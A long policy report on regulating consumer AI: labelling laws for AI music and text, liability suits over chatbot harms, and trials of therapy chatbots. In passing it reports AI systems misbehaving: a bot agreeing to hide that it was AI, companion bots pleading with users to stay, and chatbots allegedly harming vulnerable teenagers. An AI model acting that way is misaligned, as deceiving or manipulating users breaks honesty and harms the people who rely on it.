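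California passed a narrower disclosure law in 2018. SB 1001 forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the user of the bot intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law may not cover a companion that claims to be human only to keep a conversation going. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, would have required every bot to identify itself as a bot before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* describes a test by *WIRED* in which a customer service bot, playing a dermatology office, agreed to hide from a patient that it was AI.

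**Paragraph 2** requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user puts in are exempt. A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission (2026) sets out two main techniques, digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. New systems have had to comply since August. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2, and nobody has to mark material that was in circulation before August, according to the law firm Cobalt. The mark in Marta's song may help a streaming service identify it, but she can't treat the mark as a label because her listeners won't notice it.

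**Paragraph 3** requires deployers to tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them by biometric features. It applies to entertainment only occasionally, such as when a game records a player's face to work out her mood.

**Paragraph 4** requires a deployer to tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with an AI-generated actor, or a real actor made to look younger with software, would normally need a disclosure, but a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie would not. The code of practice lets a studio disclose in the credits, or a cinema on the ticket. It also mentions end credits, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement that viewers know by the time they first see the deepfake.

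Article 50 does much less for writers. The duty to label text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An unreviewed AI book on climate change therefore needs a label, but an AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't, and presumably neither does an AI-written screenplay. The Commission explains the rules as protection against deception, manipulation and fraud. An unlabelled AI novel may still mislead readers about whether a person wrote it, which is the deception novelists complain of, even if the story doesn't misinform them about real events.

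A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code. Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the half for providers, but Spotify, Deezer, Apple and the music generator Suno were not on the European Commission (2026) list of signatories in September. Companies can comply with Article 50 without signing the code.

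### Whether an invented band is a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Northbound Kites don't exist, so on a plain reading of this definition, Marta doesn't have to tell her listeners that the music is AI-generated.

The Commission reads the word more broadly. Its guidelines require only that a person "can plausibly exist", and they count whether real people were involved in making the content as part of its authenticity. A singer whom listeners take for a real woman would seem to satisfy both. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* lists plausibly existing subjects among the additions to the final guidelines, so a company that prepared from the draft may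 have missed this change.

On this reading Marta must label the song, though she can use the lighter form because music is an artistic work. The code suggests an "AI" icon beside the track, which listeners can see without clicking. Philip Lee, another law firm, lists fully AI-composed music among the uses of the EU's "fully AI-generated" icon. If the streaming app has no place for an icon, Marta's best option may be to print it on the cover art.

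She might escape the duty by presenting the singer openly as a fictional character, since the Commission doesn't count an AI voice as a deepfake when nobody is misled about whose it is. An instrumental would be a harder case because it has no voice to mistake for a person's. The Commission's reading suits the law's purpose but fits its wording awkwardly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

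### The same song under other laws

Most other places with labelling laws would not require Marta's song to carry a label that her listeners could see or hear.

| Law | Who has to mark AI content | Label for Marta's listeners? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | The generator's owner marks the file; Marta labels the song | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
| China, labelling measures of 2025 | The generator's owner, Marta and the platform | Yes |
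| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Probably not |
| India, IT rules as amended in 2026 | AI tools and large social media platforms | Possibly |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Owners of large AI generators | No |
| New York, synthetic performer law | Advertisers | No |

China's measures, in force since September 2025, are the simplest to apply because they cover all AI-generated content, whether or not it resembles anyone. They require visible or audible labels for people and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Marta would have to declare the song when she uploaded it. The platform would have to check the metadata and tell listeners that the song is AI-generated, or that it is suspected to be if the platform finds other traces of AI. A user can ask a generator for a file without the visible label, but then has to add one before publishing. The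 company that runs the generator must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Its labelling duty applies to AI businesses, but not to people who only use their tools to make something. The generator's owner therefore has to tell Marta that her song is AI-generated, but she doesn't have to tell anyone else.

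India's rules, which have applied since February 2026, cover audio that portrays a person or event so realistically that people would probably think it was real. The rules are aimed mainly at deepfakes, and whether a pop vocal "portrays" someone is debatable. If it does, the tool must put a spoken disclosure at the start of the song. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answer by technical means.

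California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Their owners must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer users a visible one, which users can decline. The act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment set August 2, 2026 as the act's starting date and will require large online platforms to show users the hidden information from January 2027. The amendment defines those platforms as social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines, and it isn't clear that this includes music streaming services.

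New York's law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose any synthetic performer they knowingly use, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Audio adverts are exempt. The law could apply to Marta only if she advertised the song with a video of her imaginary band, and even then she might qualify for an exemption for adverts that promote creative works. The law does not require films themselves to disclose synthetic performers.

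### What the platforms do

Streaming services began labelling AI music before most of these laws applied, and some go further than the laws require. The services differ mainly in whether they rely on uploaders to disclose the use of AI.

Deezer uses a detector, which would probably catch Marta whatever she said. Qobuz has announced a similar system. In June 2026, TIDAL announced that it would tag tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and stop paying royalties on them. Withholding royalties addresses the complaint about pay far more directly than a label can.

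Apple Music relies on its suppliers to declare their use of AI. Its tags cover artwork, the recording, the composition and the music video separately, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* reports that in August Apple made the tags compulsory wherever AI created a "material portion" of the content, and promised listeners a visible "Made With AI" label later in the year. If a musician tells her distributor that she recorded an AI-generated song herself, Apple's listeners may never learn otherwise.

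Spotify combines the two methods, but its most visible label describes the artist, not the music. Since September it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic AI creation. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those above a certain audience size. By default it doesn't recommend badged artists. Marta's band would qualify for the badge because of its photographs. If she replaced them with a drawing of a kite, the band might lose the badge without changing the song. A separate feature, AI Credits, describes how artists made their music, but it relies on what they choose to disclose.

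Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by AI in January 2026 and asked users to report it. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and can add a label if they don't. In 2023 Amazon's self-publishing service began asking authors whether their text, images or translations were AI-generated. This may help Amazon control a flood of machine-written books, but the company did not share the answers with readers.

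Later sections cover how well detection works and whether audiences act on labels. Even with perfect detection, a labelling rule would have to specify how much AI use requires a label.

### Where assistance ends

In July 2026 the recording industry tried to draw a clear line between AI-made and AI-assisted music, which opponents of labels most often say can't be done. It introduced two voluntary labels that are meant to work like the existing "Explicit" marker, according to ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026). A track is "AI-Generated" if AI made all of it or supplied the lead vocal or a key instrumental part, and "AI-Assisted" if people made most of it and used AI for some elements.

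The rule is clear enough to use, but it can give very different works the same label. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a song on which human musicians played and producers, with his approval, used AI to turn another man's singing into Travis's voice. Because AI produced the lead vocal, the song could well count as "AI-Generated", like Marta's. A human band's performance of an AI-written song, however, might carry the milder label or none, since the labels describe the use of AI in the recording. Apple's separate tags for recording and composition handle both cases better, although the term "material portion" leaves suppliers a lot of discretion.

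These cases are good reasons for labels to describe briefly what AI did instead of sorting all music into two categories, but they are weak reasons to have no labels. Marta's song, like anything else that comes straight from a prompt, is clearly AI-made. The greater danger is that a label becomes too broad. If every producer who removes background noise with AI has to declare it, nearly all new music will carry a label, and listeners will ignore it much as Californians ignore the cancer warnings in car parks. Article 50 avoids this by exempting standard editing.

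### The price of honesty

Labelling can also leave honest people worse off than those who hide their use of AI. Suppose Marta's band earns her €200 a month on Spotify, three-quarters of it from recommendations. If she declares the band to be an AI persona, she immediately loses the income from recommendations, about €150 a month. If she says nothing and a reviewer finds her after ten months, she has earned about €1,500 more and gets the same badge, except that listeners who tap on it see that Spotify made the decision. If her audience stays too small for a review, she may never be caught.

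A service could fix this by making a false declaration cost more than an honest one, for example by reclaiming the royalties. It would then have to be careful about mistakes, because a human musician wrongly accused of being a machine would lose money and reputation. Spotify notifies artists whose profiles its reviewers have badged and lets them appeal, which is a reasonable start. Some stigma would remain even under a fair system. The label works as intended if listeners avoid a song because they now know how Marta made it, but a label that suggests Randy Travis typed a prompt would mislead listeners into avoiding him.

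### Making artists declare their methods

The remaining objection is that the state shouldn't force artists to describe how they work. Singers have used pitch correction for decades without announcing it, and politicians seldom credit their ghostwriters on the cover. In the United States this raises a constitutional argument about compelled speech, which belongs with the case for relying on existing law. The objection also has force as a policy argument, especially for books. To find out whether a novelist took her plot from a chatbot, a regulator might have to ask for her drafts and chat history, and few readers would want that.

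The objection has less force against a platform's own rules, since an artist can publish elsewhere, and less still against hidden marks, which the generator's owner must add without the artist having to say anything. Writers also have a voluntary alternative. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" seal for books that a person wrote, allowing for minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The seal spares honest AI users a stigmatising label, but it puts the paperwork on authors who write their own books, and it too depends on the author's word. If a novel has no seal, readers can't tell whether a machine wrote it or the author never applied.

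## The case for relying on existing law and consumer choice

Opponents of new AI rules, few of whom deny that chatbots can hurt people, argue that general law already forbids the serious harms and that consumers can judge the rest better than a legislature can. Trade associations, free-market institutes and Donald Trump's administration hold versions of this view, as do some clinicians who worry most about patients who get no care at all. When ITIF sorted 28 common worries about AI in 2024, it put unhealthy attachment to AI companions among the five that needed no new policy, because hardly anyone had studied who used companions or why. That was a fair reason to wait in 2024, but it becomes weaker as more studies are published.

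### People with no therapist to turn to

In August 2024 about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas the federal government had designated as short of mental health professionals. Most designations count only psychiatrists, and an area normally qualifies only if it has no more than one psychiatrist for every 30,000 people. A county can therefore lack the designation and still have waits of several months.

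Dartmouth's announcement of its Therabot trial gave a more dramatic figure of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. This looks too high if it covers all therapists. If about 50 million American adults have one of these conditions, that ratio implies only 31,000 providers, but the country has several hundred thousand psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers. With 400,000 providers, the ratio would be 125 to one. That is still more than a therapist who sees 25 people a week can treat at once, though many of the 125 don't want therapy.

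A ban on AI therapy does not shorten the wait for a therapist. If a man in rural Nevada can't get an appointment until March, his realistic options in December are a chatbot, a friend or nothing.

Regulators reply that a shortage makes a treatment valuable only if the treatment works. Many rural areas are also short of cancer specialists, but nobody proposes selling untested cancer drugs there. The comparison is a little unfair, since talking to a chatbot about a bad week is closer to reading a self-help book, which no agency tests either. It is fairer for someone who is suicidal or psychotic, because a chatbot can respond in ways that make their condition worse. Trials are needed to establish how often AI therapy helps. Even if it usually does, the access argument doesn't justify companion chatbots that plead with users to stay, and it doesn't apply to unlabelled AI songs because there is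 no shortage of music.

### Software that changes faster than the law

Nevada's ban will apply to the chatbots of 2030 as well as those its legislators had seen in 2025, unless a later legislature changes it. ITIF warns that lawmakers who act without enough data may block unforeseen benefits.

An expiry date would partly answer this objection, because legislators would have to review the evidence after, say, four years. Regulators can also point out that better software is not always safer. An AI companion that becomes a more convincing friend may help a lonely user more, or it may keep him up later at night.

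Courts are even slower than legislatures. California took less than nine months to introduce and pass SB 243, its companion chatbot law. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI had not reached trial by December 2026, 15 months after it was filed. OpenAI has meanwhile withdrawn GPT-4o, the model at issue, from ChatGPT.

### Customers who leave or send an agent

Competition sometimes corrects bad service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, though no law required it to, after its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. But Klarna's customers can choose another way to pay at the next checkout, unlike the captive customers Doctorow has in mind.

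Consumers may soon have AI agents of their own. If Elena, the customer with the $340 double charge, could send an agent to dispute it with the furniture chain's chatbot all weekend, she would spend almost no time on it herself. The chain would gain little by stalling, since the agent wouldn't give up. This is an argument against deadlines such as those in AB 1609, California's customer service law, because agents would remove the imbalance in time that the deadlines are meant to correct.

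Companies may not let the agents in. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its browser agent from shopping through customers' Amazon accounts. Regulators could fairly reply that consumers would need a new legal right to use an agent, which would weaken the argument that agents make new law unnecessary. An agent also can't help someone who doesn't want to get away from the product, as can happen with an AI companion.

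### What consumer law already forbids

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices, with no exception for AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle an FTC complaint that it had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that sold a robot therapist without testing it against human therapists could face the same complaint.

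The FTC's authority over unfair practices is a better fit for harm that involves no deception. The agency has to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, which is close to what critics mean by corrosion. Under the same statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Hours lost to a useless chatbot might therefore qualify more easily than dependence on an AI companion.

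The regulators' best reply is that broad powers do little when an agency chooses not to use them. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping users generate fake reviews, and cited the administration's AI policy. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It has been studying companion chatbots since September 2025, including how companies test their safety and limit their effects on children, but such a study can end without charges.

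State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and many can seek penalties for a first offence. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In October a coalition of attorneys general told a court that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That is an ordinary deception claim, which a state can bring without defining a companion chatbot. But the state must show a misleading statement or omission, so a company that described its product's risks candidly would have a better defence even if the product was just as harmful.

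### A chatbot's promise about a fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a clear example of existing law applied to a new product. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

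In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded the customer who brought the claim C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

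The tribunal needed no AI statute to decide the case, but Moffatt was unusual in having kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for 15 months over a sum that many people would have given up on. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. Most bad chatbot conversations contain no false promise, and a customer who loses only an hour to being misunderstood can't recover anything under the law of misrepresentation.

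### Suing over a death

Claims for serious injury are harder to prove but more attractive to lawyers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful the company was.

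In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. Under this approach, a defect could include a missing age check but not a character's gloomy philosophy. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings gave no terms and contained no admission of liability. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

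Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a standard test for a defective product (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the cause of his death and points to problems he already had. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted (Calvert, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, 2026). The parents can accept that number and still argue that other messages harmed him.

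A California court coordinated twelve similar cases, including Raine, in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. A federal judge has refused to pause a separate case about a murder-suicide. The Daily Journal reports that he reasoned OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of users harming others and the risk of their harming themselves, and what it knew matters to whether it should have warned people.

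In one of the newer cases, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepts that theory, existing licensing statutes could achieve some of what Illinois passed a new one to do.

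Supporters of existing law disagree about how strict it should be. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability because it compensates visible harm while discouraging products whose larger benefits are hard to see. Suicides that a chatbot prevents, for example, don't lead to lawsuits. A negligence standard avoids part of this problem because a careful company doesn't have to pay, but a family suing OpenAI would then have to show what the company should have done differently, relying mostly on OpenAI's own records.

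The lawsuits may already have made companies more careful. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, before any statute required it to. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company, which also faced the FTC's inquiry and a proposed federal ban.

Liability is least useful for the slow harms that critics call corrosive. A user who becomes dependent on a companion but suffers no physical injury often has no negligence claim, because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm. Someone who has lost $12 worth of time won't hire a lawyer. A class action could combine a million such losses, but many companies' terms of use require individual arbitration and forbid class actions.

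### Compensation from a bankrupt company

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also cited high development costs and owed more than $50 million, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. The filing therefore doesn't prove that lawsuits bankrupted an otherwise healthy business.

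When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, lawsuits against it are normally halted and become claims on whatever money is left. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

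Together the two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If lawyers and bankers took $5 million, no lender had a prior claim, and injured users won claims of $50 million on top of $50 million in other debts, each creditor would get about 40 cents on the dollar. A lender with security over the company's assets would be paid first, leaving the families with less.

The buyer might owe the families nothing. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a new owner could keep offering the same characters to adults without being responsible for what the characters said before the sale. Courts are less willing to extinguish claims that people could not have known they had at the time of the sale. Families can still pursue other defendants, including Google, which can afford to pay.

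Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia used the bankruptcy to ask for nine safeguards, but a draft sale contract left out all of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company has since said that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will go with the platform.

The case shows regulators why a right to compensation is not enough when the defendant is a start-up. They could require companion companies to carry insurance, as nearly every state requires of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to check whether a chatbot was safe, and the law wouldn't need to prescribe a design. OpenAI, unlike a start-up, could pay large judgments without closing.

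### Whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment could remove much of the liability this camp relies on. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, most injury claims would probably fail unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. That test requires speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, so it is poorly suited to cases such as a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager.

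A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the argument depends on the rights of companies and users. A company chooses how its model behaves, much as an editor chooses what to print, and users have a right to receive information. If chatbot output were unprotected, a legislature could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise a governor. An advocate named Branum warns of such viewpoint-based restrictions in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, replies that the output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts.

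Bergman's reply goes too far, because it would let a state censor an AI's political answers as freely as it regulates household appliances. The users' right to receive information seems the stronger ground, and it is consistent with Bernstein's distinction between what a product expresses and how it functions. Judge Conway said at an early stage of the Garcia case that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the case settled before an appeal court could rule on the question.

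Some opponents of new rules therefore have to choose between arguing that the conversations are fully protected speech and arguing that existing law already covers negligence. If the conversations are fully protected, existing law can't easily punish that negligence, and if it can, the First Amendment is a weaker objection to a carefully written statute. Opponents could consistently argue that the law covers false advertising and defective features but not the words themselves, though this would leave families like the Raines with much less to sue over.

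Bans on AI therapy also raise the question of whether they regulate speech or conduct. The Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that speech doesn't lose protection just because a professional says it, but that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Illinois would argue that its ban regulates a service, and a company would answer that its service consists entirely of speech. If a court agreed with the company and found that the ban depends on what the chatbot says, the state would probably have to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

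### When the state may require a disclosure

Courts are usually as suspicious of laws that tell companies what to say as of laws that tell them what not to say, but they make an exception for commerce. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Requiring a bank's chatbot to say "You are talking to an AI" should pass this test easily. Requiring companies to state that AI companions damage children's social development would be legally riskier, because scientists still dispute that claim.

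Laws requiring AI labels on art are harder to defend. A song or novel is fully protected expression even when someone sells it, and the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre* (1995) that authors may stay anonymous. A novelist could argue that this right also lets her keep her use of AI private. A state would have a better chance of defending a law that required the shop or streaming service to put the label in the product listing, where it looks more like consumer information.

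The size of a label matters too. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes that required parodies to carry a label in type as large as any other text in the video. For the satirist who sued, the label would have filled the whole screen. Regulators could use labels that don't interfere with the work, such as a small icon beside a song.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters say that fifty sets of AI rules would burden small companies most, because a start-up with users in every state needs legal advice on all of them. Supporters of state law reply that the rules on these consumer uses seldom contradict each other. A companion that repeats its notice every three hours, as New York requires, breaks no rule in California. They add that removing state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave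 users with neither set of rules.

Congress has been wary of blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also asked the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output, and it called for a draft federal bill that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

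An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, an agency using power that Congress has given it, or a court can set one aside. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal move on this ground. The order can still make a state hesitate, since a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins.

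In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the largest AI developers, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it.

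The word "development" would matter a great deal for rules on these consumer uses. AB 1609 would probably survive, because its duty to connect a customer to a person concerns how a company runs its service. A rule against training a companion to foster dependence might not, because a company could call training part of development. States have mostly required notices and crisis referrals, and those requirements would be more likely to survive than the design duties that critics of companions want next.

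Congress had not enacted any such pre-emption by early December 2026, so its supporters will have to start again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to persist but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so its sponsors would probably have to offer him some pre-emption in exchange for the federal rules.

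## Does AI therapy help or harm the people who use it?

Supporters of bans on AI therapy assume that it endangers patients, while people who defend it as a way to widen access assume that it helps. Trials so far suggest that a supervised therapy chatbot reduces depression slightly over a few weeks. Nobody knows how often an unsupervised one makes people worse, because researchers often exclude the most vulnerable patients from trials and have staff monitor the rest.

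People use three kinds of product as therapists. A scripted program, such as Woebot, chooses among replies that its makers wrote in advance, so it can't invent dangerous advice, though it can badly misread what a user types. A purpose-built therapy bot, such as Therabot, uses a language model to write new replies, and its developers have trained or instructed it to treat patients. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, wasn't designed for therapy, but people use it that way. Most trials test scripted or purpose-built products, whereas the best-known lawsuits over suicides concern ChatGPT and companion characters.

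Scripted programs have the longest record. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave 70 students either Woebot or an e-book for two weeks. Woebot taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to question the thoughts that make them miserable. Depression improved by 0.44 standard deviations more among Woebot users than among e-book readers, according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. An effect that size means the average Woebot user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the readers. Darcy founded the company that made Woebot. The company withdrew the app in 2025 and said the cost of meeting FDA requirements was the reason.

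### Therabot and its waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy bot, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression.

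That percentage compares users with their own earlier scores. People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better two months later anyway. After eight weeks, scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot's depressed users and by 4.2 points among depressed people on the waiting list. The difference of 3.7 points is a much better estimate of the chatbot's effect.

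Even that estimate may be too high. Comparison with a waiting list accounts for natural recovery, but people given the app also expect to improve and may rate their mood higher as a result. People on the waiting list know that help is coming, so they may put off looking for a therapist and end up worse than if they had never joined the trial. Researchers can reduce these distortions by giving the comparison group something useful to do. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared an app with the PDF workbook that patients often receive in ordinary care, though most of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app.

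Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, a safeguard that a consumer product might lack. They intervened 15 times because they feared for a user's safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice. A research team can manage 28 interventions for 106 users, but at the same rate an app with a million users would need more than 260,000.

### The trials of 2026

Newer trials are larger or last longer, and some have better comparison groups.

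| Product | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf, a CBT app with a chatbot | 1,964 Mexican women in distress | Access six months later | Six months | Mental health 0.29 standard deviations better |
| Kai, a therapy bot | 995 Israeli students in distress | Group therapy, or a waiting list | 12 weeks | Anxiety about two points lower, out of 21, than in either comparison group |
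| ChatMind, a therapy bot, and ChatGPT | 147 adults | No treatment | Three weeks | Both better on one depression scale, with no clear effect on other measures |
| A CBT chatbot using GPT-3.5 | 90 young adults in China with anxiety | Student counsellors, or no treatment | Four weeks | Neither chatbot nor counsellors clearly beat no treatment |
| A maternal health chatbot | 400 pregnant people and new parents in the United States | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No difference in anxiety or depression |

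The Mindsurf trial is the strongest evidence that these products can help. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) found at least moderate depression in 50% of women with access to the app and 62% of those without. Severe depression and anxiety also became rarer, which is some reassurance about harm. Users spent only 242 minutes on the app over six months, about as long as five therapy sessions. Fewer than one in ten still used it at the end, but most of the benefit lasted. When the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six, use rose by 39% but mental health didn't improve further. Perhaps the women had already learned what they needed, such as a better bedtime routine.

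The comparison group was waiting for the app, so hope may have inflated this result too. To check whether women were saying what the researchers wanted to hear, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis. This didn't enlarge the effect, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out a real lift in mood from getting something new.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy bot with ChatGPT, which few trials have included. They found no clear difference on any measure, but with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could easily have missed a modest one. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Only 39% of the therapy bot's users completed every session, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's. By contrast, Ye, Chen and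 colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, studied 45 students, who kept up mindfulness exercises better with a purpose-built bot than with a general one. Both trials are too small to show which kind of product people will stick with.

The two disappointing trials also have limits. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), the Chinese researchers used a model that was already old when they ran the trial in 2024. The maternal health chatbot was not a therapy bot, and Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, notes that its heavier users had higher anxiety scores. The chatbot may have made them anxious, or people who were already anxious may have asked it more questions.

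Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI products. On average, the products reduced depression by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, roughly one point on the PHQ-9, and had no clear effect on anxiety. With a stricter statistical method, the margin of error for depression included no benefit. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias, and few followed patients beyond three months.

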